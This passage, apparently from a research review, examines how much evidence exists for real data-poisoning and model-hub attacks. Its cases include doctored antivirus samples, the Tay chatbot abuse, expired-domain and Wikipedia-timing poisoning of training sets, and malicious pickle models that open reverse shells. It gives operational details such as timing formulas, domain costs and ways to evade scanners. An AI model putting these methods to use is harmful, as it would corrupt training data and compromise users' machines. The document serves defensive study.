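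Of the cases from this decade, this one has the best evidence of harm. The victim published the mechanism and the damage, and the false detections came a day after the doctored files. Microsoft's security staff later treated the case as relevant to trained models too. Parikh (2018) cited the 2013 slides in *Protecting the Protector*, a talk on defending the machine learning in Microsoft's Defender product. The slides don't name a culprit, and Batchelder told Reuters he had instructed his team not to look for one.

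### The evidence against Kaspersky

The two former employees described much the same method. They said that Kaspersky's researchers spent weeks or months working out how rival products detected malware, and that engineers then injected bad code into common programs and sent the altered files anonymously to VirusTotal. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and said the campaign peaked between 2009 and 2013. They said the motives were to gain market share and to take revenge on companies that Eugene Kaspersky, the co-founder, thought were copying his work.

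AVG and Avast both received doctored files. AVG's former chief technology officer recalled about four waves a year over roughly four years, ending in early 2013. Avast found altered network drivers in several language versions, and its chief operating officer suspected that skilled malware writers had made them for fun.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". Its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, wrote in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015) that the company had been a victim itself. For several months it had received slightly altered copies of the programs for Steam (a gaming platform), QQ (a Chinese messaging service) and Mail.ru's game centre. Its systems judged the copies malicious and stored them. The false alarms started only in November 2012, after the real makers released updates that closely resembled the stored files. A poisoned entry could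 therefore go unnoticed in a database for months before it caused any harm.

Eugene Kaspersky said the attackers had put the malicious code exactly where automated systems would search for it, as if they knew how those systems worked. That would fit either a rival antivirus company or a skilled malware author, and companies at a closed industry meeting in 2013 considered both. Kaspersky's company claimed to be a victim, which doesn't rule out that it was also an attacker, and it declined to give Reuters copies of the samples.

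Two weeks after the first story, Reuters reported on emails from 2009. In one, as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*, Eugene Kaspersky wrote of AVG that he increasingly wanted "to smack them with their falses", meaning false positives. In another, he said a similar trick had helped Kaspersky Lab in China in 2002 and 2003. A Chinese expert told Reuters anonymously that Kaspersky had faked some of its own detections there, and that a local competitor had copied them and caused trouble on its customers' machines. Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails "may not be legitimate".

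If the emails are genuine, they are strong evidence that Eugene Kaspersky wanted to attack AVG and fairly good evidence that his company had done something similar in China. They don't confirm that an attack on AVG took place. Reuters also said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer files at Microsoft.

Sharov doubted the accusation because he thought a company that analyses every file itself can't be fooled in this way. But Microsoft did analyse the files, as did Kaspersky by its own account, and both were fooled. The 2013 attack is well established, while the accusation against Kaspersky relies on anonymous witnesses and disputed emails.

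### How much did Tay learn?

Surveys and policy papers regularly cite the abuse of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a poisoning attack. Tay's abusers planned in public, so much more is known about them than about whoever sent the printer files, but the effect of their abuse on the system is far less clear.

Microsoft released Tay on Wednesday 23 March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging services. The bot imitated a 19-year-old American woman, and Microsoft advertised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog whose author searched the tweets and message-board threads, gives the best timeline. The first thread about Tay on 4chan's politics board started at 11:00. For almost six hours, the board's users provoked the bot more or less at random. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would obey the command "repeat after me", and at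 16:55 somebody posted instructions on 4chan with an example. Tay went offline that evening, having posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. The company first said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Fortune, 2016). On Thursday a spokesperson told eWeek that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and attributed Tay's behaviour to a coordinated attack that exploited a specific vulnerability. The Next Web (2016) noted that Microsoft did not describe the vulnerability.

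Tay could have produced an offensive tweet in several ways. The bot might have repeated a user's words on command, which isn't poisoning because it changes nothing in the system. It might have stored a user's words and reused them later with someone else, or adjusted a model in response to them, and in either case the abuse would have altered Tay's later behaviour. Or it might have produced the tweet from material that Microsoft had given it before release, without any influence from the attackers.

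The blog's author at first argued that text entered through "repeat after me" became part of Tay's language system and resurfaced in later conversations. The author then looked for examples, found no sign that Tay had reused any of the text, and withdrew the claim. Tay seemed to repeat the text once, and the trolls then spread screenshots. This makes the press coverage less reliable, because a screenshot can leave out the command that produced the tweet.

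The Verge's report, which Zeus News reproduces, found that copying explained many of Tay's nastiest tweets but not some of the stranger ones. For example, when asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais is an atheist, Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." The blog's author found the same exchange and thought it was an ordinary mistake by a program that joins related phrases from a large body of text. The tweet is offensive nonsense, but Tay could have produced it without any material from 4chan.

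The timing also suggests that the "repeat after me" command mattered more than learning. By the author's reading, hours of abuse before 16:50 got laughs but did not poison the bot. That isn't conclusive, since a system that learns from conversation may need some hours to change, and the author had no access to Tay's code. It also isn't publicly known whether the command was built in or learned. Built in seems more likely, since older chatbots had the same command.

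There are still reasons to think that Tay took in some of the abuse. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) objected to the word "learning" but reported that Microsoft designed Tay to incorporate text from its conversations. A commenter on the blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version, called Tay a search engine and "NOT AI". Nobody has verified this, but if it is true, the case may be closer to retrieval manipulation than to poisoning.

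The blog quotes a story from the forum Hacker News that shows what better evidence would look like. In the story, a developer's chatbot started making racist remarks a day or two after he switched it on. He read the logs and traced the remarks to one vitriolic user. He left the bot running, and over some months of other conversations it became much less racist, though it never stopped entirely. The comment is anonymous, but it includes what is missing for Tay: a source for the bad text, a later change in behaviour, and a partial recovery as other text diluted it.

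Microsoft could have run the same check on Tay's logs by looking for abusive phrases that one user supplied and the bot later used with another. It has never published such a comparison, and no one seems to have counted how many of the 96,000 tweets were offensive, let alone how many followed a command to repeat. The attack on Tay was real, and its result was embarrassing. Some abuse probably reached the material Tay drew on, but most of its notorious output looks like copying.

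### The mutant ransomware of 2020

In 2020, the antivirus company McAfee reported another case involving VirusTotal. Its Advanced Threat Research team noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). Someone had submitted many samples to the platform within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings, their code was 74% to 98% the same, and they all had the same compile time, the recorded time at which a program was built. The researchers concluded that someone had run one original file through metame, a tool that rewrites a program's instructions so that each copy looks different.

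The 2020 ATLAS entry, *added VirusTotal case-study*, credits Christiaan Beek of McAfee. It reports that several antivirus companies classified the mutants as members of the ransomware family, even though most of the mutants would not run. It also claims that the samples poisoned the dataset that machine learning models used to identify the family.

This could plausibly damage a classifier. Suppose a company trains one on 200 varied samples of a ransomware family, and an attacker adds 800 mutants of a single sample. Four fifths of the examples now descend from one file. Because training reduces the average error, which now depends mostly on those examples, the model may come to rely on the file's quirks, such as its compile time or a pattern left by the rewriting tool. It could then get worse at detecting other versions of the same ransomware. It might also label ambiguous files as this family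 more often, because the family has become so common in the data.

For the attack to work, the company must, among other things, train on the new files without first removing near-duplicates, and these are easy to group because they share a compile time. The labels are also less wrong than those of 2013. Flagging a broken copy of ransomware is technically a false alarm because the file can't hurt anyone, but customers don't need that file the way they need working printers.

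The record doesn't name any company whose model changed or give accuracy figures from before and after the uploads. It also doesn't identify the uploader, and PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* lists the actor as unknown. The claim that the uploader intended to poison a model is therefore an inference. It seems at least as likely that the uploader was preparing to evade detection, since someone testing which rewritten copies escape detection would also produce a batch, upload it, and read the verdicts.

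Other catalogues add no independent support. AVID (2023), the AI Vulnerability Database, lists the case under "ingest poisoning", but its entry copies the ATLAS study and credits the same McAfee team. McAfee's evidence establishes only that someone put misleading samples where antivirus companies would collect them, and that several companies accepted the label.

### What the attackers needed to know

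These attackers used channels that the operators had opened to the public, as did the spammers who reported their own mail to Gmail as "not spam". Anyone could talk to Tay or upload a file to VirusTotal. The people who abused Tay needed no technical skill once the instructions were on 4chan, and whoever made the mutant ransomware used a ready-made tool.

The attack on Microsoft required a good knowledge of how antivirus products generate and share signatures. The attacker seems to have acquired some of it by trial and error, sending in files and watching how companies reacted. This was quite different from the optimisation that Jagielski and colleagues used on the warfarin data. Nothing in the accounts of Tay, the doctored printer files or the mutant ransomware suggests that anyone used that kind of optimisation or planted a trigger for a learned backdoor.

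The antivirus industry's own publications are a more likely source of ideas than academic papers. In 2010, Kaspersky showed journalists how readily false verdicts spread and handed out the sample files. But this demonstration probably didn't start the waves of doctored files, which had begun in about 2009 if AVG's former technology chief remembered correctly. In October 2013, Batchelder and Jia went further by presenting what they called an "evil recipe" for turning antivirus products into weapons, along with the fixes. Two years later, security executives told Reuters that false positives had become much less of a problem.

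## The first attempts to count attacks, 2017 to 2024

After *BadNets* appeared in 2017, research on poisoning and backdoors grew quickly. By 2022, Cinà and colleagues had classified around 45 attack methods and more than 70 defences for image models alone. Fewer researchers investigated whether anyone was using such attacks outside the laboratory. Some surveyed people who build machine learning systems, others re-examined the published cases, and one team searched two public datasets for traces of tampering.

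### What companies feared in 2020

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations on behalf of Microsoft. At each one they spoke to a developer who built the models and to the person responsible for security. Ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity, five in healthcare and four in government. The interviewers went through a list of published attacks and asked which would affect the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing (copying a model by querying it) and four chose backdoored models. Each organisation could choose only one attack, but the answers across the full list add up to 29, so the count contains a small error.

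These numbers measure how worried the organisations were. The survey's findings don't include a count of the attacks they had suffered, and many might not have been able to give one. Only five said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and 22 of the 25 that answered said they did not secure their machine learning systems. One security analyst, whose daily problems were phishing and malware, said the subject "looks futuristic".

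Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning topped the list because of the attack on Tay, and a financial technology company did name that attack as its concern. If that explanation is right, the ranking was partly due to a case in which most of the notorious output was probably copied text.

### Two reports from 139 practitioners

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) used an anonymous online questionnaire to ask 139 people who work with machine learning whether they had ever experienced a "circumvention" of an AI system or workflow. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and eight of them reported more than four circumventions.

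The questionnaire then asked for a short description of each of the 24 cases. Nine replies were empty or too vague to classify, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The remaining five described attacks on machine learning itself. Three of these were evasion attacks, including two on image recognition in self-driving vehicles that the participants doubted were deliberate. The other two, or 1.4% of the sample, were poisoning attacks.

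One of the two poisoning replies mentions only "ML systems being retrained to provide false outputs". The other describes employees of a partner company who label training data, feel threatened by automation, and "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". Deliberate mislabelling counts as poisoning, though stalling does not, and these employees had direct access to the data. Because the survey was anonymous, Grosse and colleagues had only the text of the replies. Two researchers read and classified each reply, which checks that the category fits the description, but not that the event happened.

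Later questions brought out a few more possible cases. One participant had seen poisoning, but only during a penetration test. Another described a malware family so common in the training data that it had "warped the model into performing worse" than its predecessor. The participant blamed a badly configured filter and said it was not an attack, though the damage was of the same kind that the mutant ransomware of 2020 was supposed to cause.

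The 1.4% figure is an unreliable estimate of the rate at which companies suffer poisoning. Even in a random sample of 139, two cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%, and this sample was not random. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and by messaging members of online communities, one of them devoted to a toolkit for testing attacks on models. People recruited this way may notice attacks that others would miss, but under a third of the participants reported any knowledge of attacks on machine learning.

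To check how seriously to take stated concern, Grosse and colleagues also asked survey participants to rate an invented threat, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it well below the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it.

Researchers have continued to study practitioners' views. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) includes interviews with industry professionals. The interviews test whether a person's background affects their concern, whether people learn about attacks through hacking contests, whether company policies are sound, and whether time, ethics and money affect the adoption of security practices. None of these hypotheses concerns how often attacks happen.

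### Tracing the claim that "several sources confirm" poisoning

A year after the survey of 139 practitioners, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning: Are We There Yet?* that machine learning was not yet secure against poisoning. They also wrote, "Several sources confirm that poisoning is already carried out in practice." For this they cited only a 2022 literature survey by largely the same team. That survey makes the same claim and cites two papers and several news stories.

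One of the two papers is the questionnaire study, so the evidence is the two anonymous replies. Grosse is an author of all three works. The other paper, by Sean McGregor in 2020, is on the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of "real world AI failures". A failure doesn't require an attacker, so a reader would still have to find and check the entries that involve poisoning.

Apart from Tay, the news stories are even weaker evidence. The survey says that a Chinese and a Korean chatbot "shared its fate" but doesn't say that anyone tried to corrupt them. It says another attack "showed how to poison" a search engine's auto-complete feature, which sounds like a demonstration. The mislabelled pictures in Google's image search may never have affected training.

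Cinà and colleagues are nevertheless right that people had poisoned working systems. The best evidence is the 2011 study of webmail accounts that spammers used to vote "not spam", which their sentence does not cite. The references they did choose look stronger with each repetition. By 2023, another paper by Grosse's group was citing the two replies as "cases of poisoning in the wild". Repetition also made the figures on worry look stronger. The 2023 article calls poisoning the most feared threat among companies that work with machine learning, based on ten organisations that chose it in the Microsoft interviews.

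### Do real attackers use the published methods?

Apruzzese and colleagues studied what attackers do in practice, in work known by the slogan "Real attackers don't compute gradients". A gradient measures how much a small change to each part of an input would alter a model's output. Many published evasion attacks use it to find the smallest change that will fool the model. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues worked with people in industry and could not identify any attacker who did this.

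Three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cited the finding and gave reasons why it should hold for software that detects network intrusions. An outsider can't see a deployed detector's gradients and usually can't query it either, while simple changes to the traffic are trivially easy to make and need no knowledge of the model. These reasons concern what attackers can access. The paper's evidence about actual attackers comes from the earlier work.

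The slogan is mainly about evasion, but it also fits the confirmed poisoning cases. Pressing "Not Spam" from a stolen account or pasting malware fragments into a printer installer doesn't require computing a gradient. The attack on the warfarin models, by contrast, works by following a gradient through the training process.

Ordinary attackers may be able to plant learned backdoors. The digit experiment in *BadNets* needed only doctored images with false labels, and the victim's usual training program can create the backdoor from them. The absence of attackers who compute gradients is therefore evidence that mathematically optimised poisoning is not being used, but it is little evidence about whether cruder poisoning is.

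*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reexamined individual cases, taking most from MITRE's ATLAS and adding well-known papers that called their attacks "practical" or "real-world". It recorded why each case might be weaker evidence of risk than it appears. In some, a realistic attacker would not have achieved their goal. In others, academics had carried out the attack without malice, sometimes against a live product, or it was unclear who would want to carry it out. The paper also marked cases where the defender could have prevented most of the harm with measures outside machine learning.

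That last criterion needs care, because it concerns how to respond to an attack, not whether one took place. For instance, Microsoft's fixes after the 2013 attack were ordinary engineering, but the harm to its customers was real. Only the remark about academics is relevant to counting attacks. It excludes the same kind of case as the first of the four questions in the opening section, which is whether there was a real adversary.

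### How much training data can outsiders reach?

A poisoner needs access to training data. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) examined how often outsiders have it. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners answered at least part of their questionnaire. Of these, 71.6% said that third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. A backdoor attacker also has to submit an input containing the trigger, and only 4.7% of participants gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model's inputs.

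Inaccessible training data can still come from public sources. Among participants whose training data was inaccessible, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but 10% took more than three quarters of it from them. Of all participants, 48.1% fine-tuned models that someone else had built, which an attacker could corrupt without access to the victim's data.

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the assumptions in published attacks. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed even more. Few participants got a share of their training data in that range from public sources. The real mismatch is probably larger, because an attacker who can post on the web controls only a tiny part of what a company collects there. The important questions are whether that tiny part is enough for an attack and whether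 the attacker can be sure the company will collect it.

### Buying expired addresses in image datasets

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker could change the data in ten public datasets. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet carried out a real attack on a web-scale dataset. They thought one reason might be that hundreds of papers had assumed an attacker could change the training data and had not worked out how.

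Their first method, split-view poisoning, exploits how large image datasets are published. LAION-5B, for instance, is a list of five billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. The publisher does not distribute the pictures themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone training on them must download each one from its address, perhaps years after the publisher made the list. By then some of the domain names will have expired, and whoever buys one can put any picture at the listed address while the caption stays the same.

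Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in the datasets in May and August 2022 and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the roughly 408 million images listed in LAION-400M, and an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of at least 0.05%. For FaceScrub, an older and much smaller set of celebrity photographs, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.61%. At July 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images.

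New datasets are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. Building the list had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the domains to expire.

An expired domain is useful to a poisoner only if people still download images from it. To find out whether they do, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset, the three for sale that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and recorded every request to those domains. Their server received about 15 million requests a month, many from search engines and other automated visitors. To filter these out, they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. By this strict test, they could have poisoned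 more than 800 downloads in six months. They didn't poison any, since their server answered every image request with a "not found" error.

They then tested whether the attack would work on a model, using a local copy of LAION-400M. Since a buyer can't alter captions, they chose images that they could afford to control and whose existing captions suited the attack, and replaced them in the copy. They then trained a model to match pictures with captions. With 1,000 replaced images, about 0.00025% of the dataset, they could make the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, they made the filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, classify a harmless picture as unsafe over 90% of the time.

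That share of the data is at least 40,000 times smaller than the 10% to 30% that most older papers assumed. The goal was also far more modest, since each attack changed how the model treated one particular image.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

The second method, frontrunning, targets datasets built from copies of a website made at known times. Wikipedia does not allow developers to crawl its live site and publishes snapshots instead. At the time of the study, it made a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but an attacker can time a false edit to be live when the snapshot reaches the page. The edit then stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site ten minutes later.

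The snapshot program took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Wikipedia published the starting time. An attacker could therefore estimate when the program would reach article $i$ from how long it took last time:

$$\hat t_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the start of the current snapshot, and the terms in brackets give the time between the start of the previous snapshot and when the article was copied. If the program copied an article five hours after it started last time, and starts at 01:00 today, it should copy that article at about 06:00. Wikipedia didn't publish when each article was copied, but Carlini and colleagues worked it out from which edits appeared in the previous snapshot. Most of their predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes.

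An attacker who edits too late misses the snapshot, and one who edits too early gives editors time to undo the change. To find the best compromise, the researchers estimated the share of edits that would survive if the attacker made each one at time $\hat t_i + a$:

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \bigl(1 - p_{\text{rev}}(\hat t_i + a;\, t_i^{\text{high}})\bigr)\cdot \mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat t_i + a \le t_i^{\text{low}}\bigr]$$

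$D$ is the set of articles, and $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the probability that an editor reverts the change before the snapshot. The last factor is 1 if the edit is in time and 0 otherwise. The researchers knew the true copying time only to within an interval. They counted an edit as late if it came after the start of that interval, $t_i^{\text{low}}$, and used the end, $t_i^{\text{high}}$, to estimate the chance of a reversal. Both choices make the attack look harder than it is. The best value of $a$ gave 0.065.

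The 6.5% figure means that if somebody made one false edit to every Wikipedia article, about 6.5% of the edits would end up in the snapshot. People often repeat it as a claim that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, but Wikipedia would block such an account long before it finished, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. For a single article, each attempt has roughly a one in fifteen chance of success, and a patient attacker could try again or pick a page that few people watch. Smaller editions were often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages the researchers analysed, 22 were more vulnerable than English, with one reaching 25.3%.

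The researchers calculated all of this from public records. They made no edits because they thought it would be unethical to vandalise Wikipedia to measure how quickly its editors respond.

### Had anyone done it already?

The expired-domain attack was cheap and had been possible for years, so Carlini and colleagues thought it plausible that someone had already used it. They looked for domains whose owner and images had both changed since a dataset's release.

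The original pictures were available for comparison for Conceptual Captions 3M, a set of 3.3 million images. Among domains that hosted more than ten images, only one fitted the description. A speculator had bought it, and it returned an advertisement in place of every picture. An exact comparison of the files produced two more candidates, but in both cases the registration had only lapsed, the owner had not changed, and the images had been saved in a different format.

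LAION-400M was harder to check because the researchers no longer had the original files, only numerical summaries of them. By August 2022, about 183 million images differed at least slightly from those summaries. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and none looked malicious.

This is the most direct search for web-scale poisoning among the early studies, and it found nothing. That is fairly good evidence that nobody had attacked Conceptual Captions 3M by buying domains that hosted many of its images. The evidence is weaker for LAION-400M, because about 4.2 million domains hosted at least one changed image and the researchers could check only a small sample. Subtle changes might also have passed the comparison of summaries. In either dataset, an attacker who hacked a website or had owned it all along would not have matched the pattern.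 The search did not cover the Wikipedia attack.

Feasibility studies test whether an attack could work, not whether anyone has carried one out. Carlini and colleagues showed that the domains were for sale, that people still downloaded from them, and that a model trained on replaced images would misbehave. A real case requires all three to happen together, and someone who wants the result. That person would have to buy the domains before the victim downloads the data, get the images past the victim's filters, and wait for a model that may never be released. Criminals already buy expired domains to spread malware or show advertisements, so the skill is common. But those schemes pay quickly, while a poisoner may not find out for a year whether the attack worked.

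In response to the findings, six of the ten datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. But of the 2.9 million images from Conceptual Captions 3M that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their originals exactly, so a developer who requires a match loses 1.8 million mostly harmless images. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, including the image part of Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

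## Malicious files and suspected backdoors on public model hubs, 2023 to 2026

An attacker who cannot reach a developer's training data can offer the developer a finished model instead. In a 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, nearly half of the practitioners fine-tuned models built by others, and hubs such as Hugging Face are an obvious place to get them.

PoisonGPT, an altered language model that researchers uploaded to Hugging Face in 2023, was an exercise, although people often cite it as an attack of this kind. It showed that an altered model could stay on the hub unnoticed. The change was in the model's weights, so a malware scanner would have found nothing.

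Most of the malicious uploads that researchers have reported since then carry code payloads instead, which attack the computer that opens the file.

### Why opening a model file can run a program

Developers share models as files. Some file formats store only the weights, so loading one copies tables of numbers into memory. Other formats store the whole model as a software object, including its structure and any custom steps, and the loading program has to rebuild that object.

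Python's usual tool for this is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order. One kind imports a function by name, and another calls that function with values from the file. A harmless file might import the function that builds a table and call it with the stored weights. But Python doesn't restrict which functions a pickle file can name, so a malicious file can name one that runs operating-system commands. The command then runs with the permissions of whoever opened the file, often before they have used the model.

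In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) sorted 15 formats by this risk. They rated pickle and its close relatives the riskiest, and put the formats of TensorFlow and Keras, two common toolkits for building models, in the middle. A Keras file can contain a "Lambda layer", a step that the model's author wrote in ordinary Python, and a TensorFlow file can include operations that read or write other files. Zhao and colleagues knew of no way to run code from several other formats, including Hugging Face's Safetensors, which accepts only numerical data.

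These ratings can go out of date or depend on the user's settings. The list rates NumPy's array files as safe, but Ali and Case found four malicious uploads in that format (*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, 2026). A NumPy file can contain pickled objects, whose code runs when the file is loaded if the user has turned on the option that allows this. The newer Keras format was also supposed to be safe, but *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) reports that a flaw disclosed in early 2025 let such files run code on loading even in Keras's safe mode.

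Hubs can't easily ban the risky formats, because over 55% of the models on Hugging Face in July 2024 used some form of pickle. PyTorch, the most popular toolkit there, has a restricted mode that accepts only what it needs to read weights. Digregorio and colleagues found that this mode rejected 38% of the harmless models in a shared test set. This is partly by design, since the mode is meant to reject files that contain the model's structure as well as its weights. But a user who needs one of those models has a strong reason to turn the protection off.

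Datasets on Hugging Face could run code too. Some came with a loading script, a short program that prepares the data. At the time of the 2024 study, the user's computer ran this script by default. Zhao and colleagues found scripts in 6,578 of 176,386 datasets and judged nine of them malicious. The malicious scripts attack the user's computer, so these are not cases of data poisoning, and the training examples may be perfectly good. Hugging Face was planning to require the user's explicit permission before loading scripts could run.

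Safe file formats such as Safetensors prevent a model file from running hidden code when it loads, but they do not protect against a backdoor the model learned in training. The backdoor in the BadNets stop-sign network would still work if the network were loaded from a Safetensors file.

### What the real uploads did

Several of the files open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's server that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. In 2024, the security company JFrog reported a repository containing such a file, baller423/goober2. The "silent backdoor" in the title of JFrog's report means a way into the computer, not a trigger that the model has learned.

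Zhao and colleagues then found a similar payload in a repository called baller10, with separate versions for Windows and Unix-like systems. The same account had uploaded ten malicious models, which connected to servers in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. Zhao and colleagues think the attackers may have used proxy servers to hide their location. The models were labelled "for research use" and carried warnings against downloading them, which would be unusual for an attacker seeking victims. The uploader's intent is unclear, but anyone who ignored the warnings would have handed over control of their computer.

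The same study found a dataset whose loading script closed the Chrome browser, decrypted the user's saved passwords and cookies, and sent them to a remote server. This is harder to explain as research, because proving that a script can run doesn't require collecting anyone's passwords.

Ali and Case describe four uploads from 2026 that they call real-world malware. The first appeared on 27 March and claimed to be a version of Qwen2, a family of language models. A model of the advertised size needs about 300 megabytes, but the weights file was 10.2 kilobytes. Loading it opened a reverse shell to a server in Amazon's cloud. Hugging Face's scanners missed it for three days, during which it had 108 downloads. Hugging Face removed it within two days of Ali and Case's report.

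The second was disguised as a LoRA file, a small add-on that adapts a larger model to a new task. It collected details of the computer, its user accounts and its settings, and sent them to outside servers. Hugging Face's scanner had already flagged this one, and it had no downloads when Ali and Case found it. It was still on the site in September 2026.

The other two were found in a longer run that ended on 19 August. One posed as MiniLM, a small language model, and started command shells as it loaded. The other posed as a Llama model, searched the user's command history for passwords and opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face disabled access to the fake Llama model after Ali and Case reported it.

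Download counts are a poor guide to how many people these files harmed. The false MiniLM had 126 downloads when Ali and Case detected it, less than an hour after it appeared. The most downloaded malicious file in their earlier scan had 192 downloads, and its name included "scanner-bypass-poc" ("poc" stands for proof of concept). Few people would knowingly choose either file, so automated programs probably account for many of the downloads. Zhao and colleagues' scanner ran on an internal copy of Hugging Face kept by the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. Neither study identifies anyone whose computer an uploader took over.

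The false Qwen2 model has an unusually close link to published research. Its uploader packaged the payload in an old PyTorch format that many scanners handle badly. Tong Liu and colleagues had described this way of evading scanners in a 2025 paper, and Ali and Case know of no earlier use of it outside research. The timing is consistent with the uploader having read the paper, but they could also have found the weakness by trying old formats until one got through. If the uploader did learn from the paper, it helped them hide ordinary malware, not poison a model.

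### Three scans and their rates

Three research teams have searched Hugging Face for malicious model files on a large scale. They used quite different methods.

Zhao and colleagues built MalHug, which analyzes files without running them. It looks for calls to dangerous functions, traces the data that flows into them, and compares the code with known malicious patterns. For example, code that reads system information and passes it to a network function would look like data theft. Experienced researchers then reviewed the results by hand.

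Digregorio and colleagues loaded each model and watched what it did to the computer. They had first recorded the normal behaviour of 600 harmless models they generated themselves and about 1,000 more from the hub. Loading was very predictable, and a short list of permitted actions covered it. Their program, RE-MOAT, flags anything else, such as an attempt to contact a remote server while loading a local file.

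ModelShield, which Ali and Case built, also runs the models, but it searches for sequences of actions that add up to an attack. For example, it reports a theft if a program reads a password file, then opens a connection and sends roughly the same number of bytes. Reading the file alone doesn't trigger an alarm.

| Scan | What the team examined | Malicious | Rate per 100,000 | Tests among the finds |
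|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 model repositories on Hugging Face, July 2024 | 91 | 12.9 | Some |
| Digregorio and colleagues | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025 | 23 | 29.5 | No breakdown |
| Ali and Case | 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 41 | 39.0 | Probably at least 35 |
| Ali and Case | 40,000 models uploaded to ModelScope and Kaggle in the same weeks | 0 | 0 | None |

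The first three rows measure different things, so they don't show a threefold increase in two years. Zhao and colleagues counted repositories, including 133,058 that held no model. Leaving those out raises their rate to 15.9. Digregorio and colleagues counted individual files, and one repository can hold several. They also searched only for PyTorch and Keras models, which left out many files in formats that can't run code. They then dropped about 12% of the files they collected because these needed extra software to run.

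The age of the uploads also matters. Zhao and colleagues examined everything they could access on the hub, including models that had been there for years, so Hugging Face had had time to remove some of the malicious ones. Ali and Case scanned new uploads, often within days, and caught several files that have since disappeared.

The scans also differ in method. In their large scan, Digregorio and colleagues only loaded the files, whereas Ali and Case also ran the models on made-up inputs. Ali and Case recorded 19 of their 41 finds as acting when the models were run. Counting only the 22 recorded at loading gives a rate of 21 per 100,000, which is lower than Digregorio and colleagues' figure for the year before. The apparent rise between those two scans therefore depends on whether the finds from running the models are counted.

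No malicious models were found on ModelScope (run by the Chinese company Alibaba) or Kaggle (a site for data scientists). At Hugging Face's rate, 40,000 models should have included about 16 malicious ones, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for finding none. But Hugging Face's rate includes files uploaded to test scanners. If only the two uploads that Ali and Case call real-world malware count, the expected number on the other two hubs is less than one. The result is therefore good evidence that people who test scanners upload their work to Hugging Face, but almost no evidence about where criminals upload malware.

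### What the other 39 files were

Ali and Case list all 41 malicious models by name. Of the 39 that they don't call real-world malware, 35 have names containing words such as "bypass", "poc", "security-test" or "rce" (remote code execution). Three accounts uploaded 19 of the 41 models. One of those accounts uploaded nine, most of them named after the function that the uploader had used to get past a scanner.

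These models look like the work of people testing scanners, possibly to report the gaps or to show off. The names don't prove intent, because a criminal could call a file a proof of concept as cover. But that name would probably deter users from loading the file, and most of these models had no downloads.

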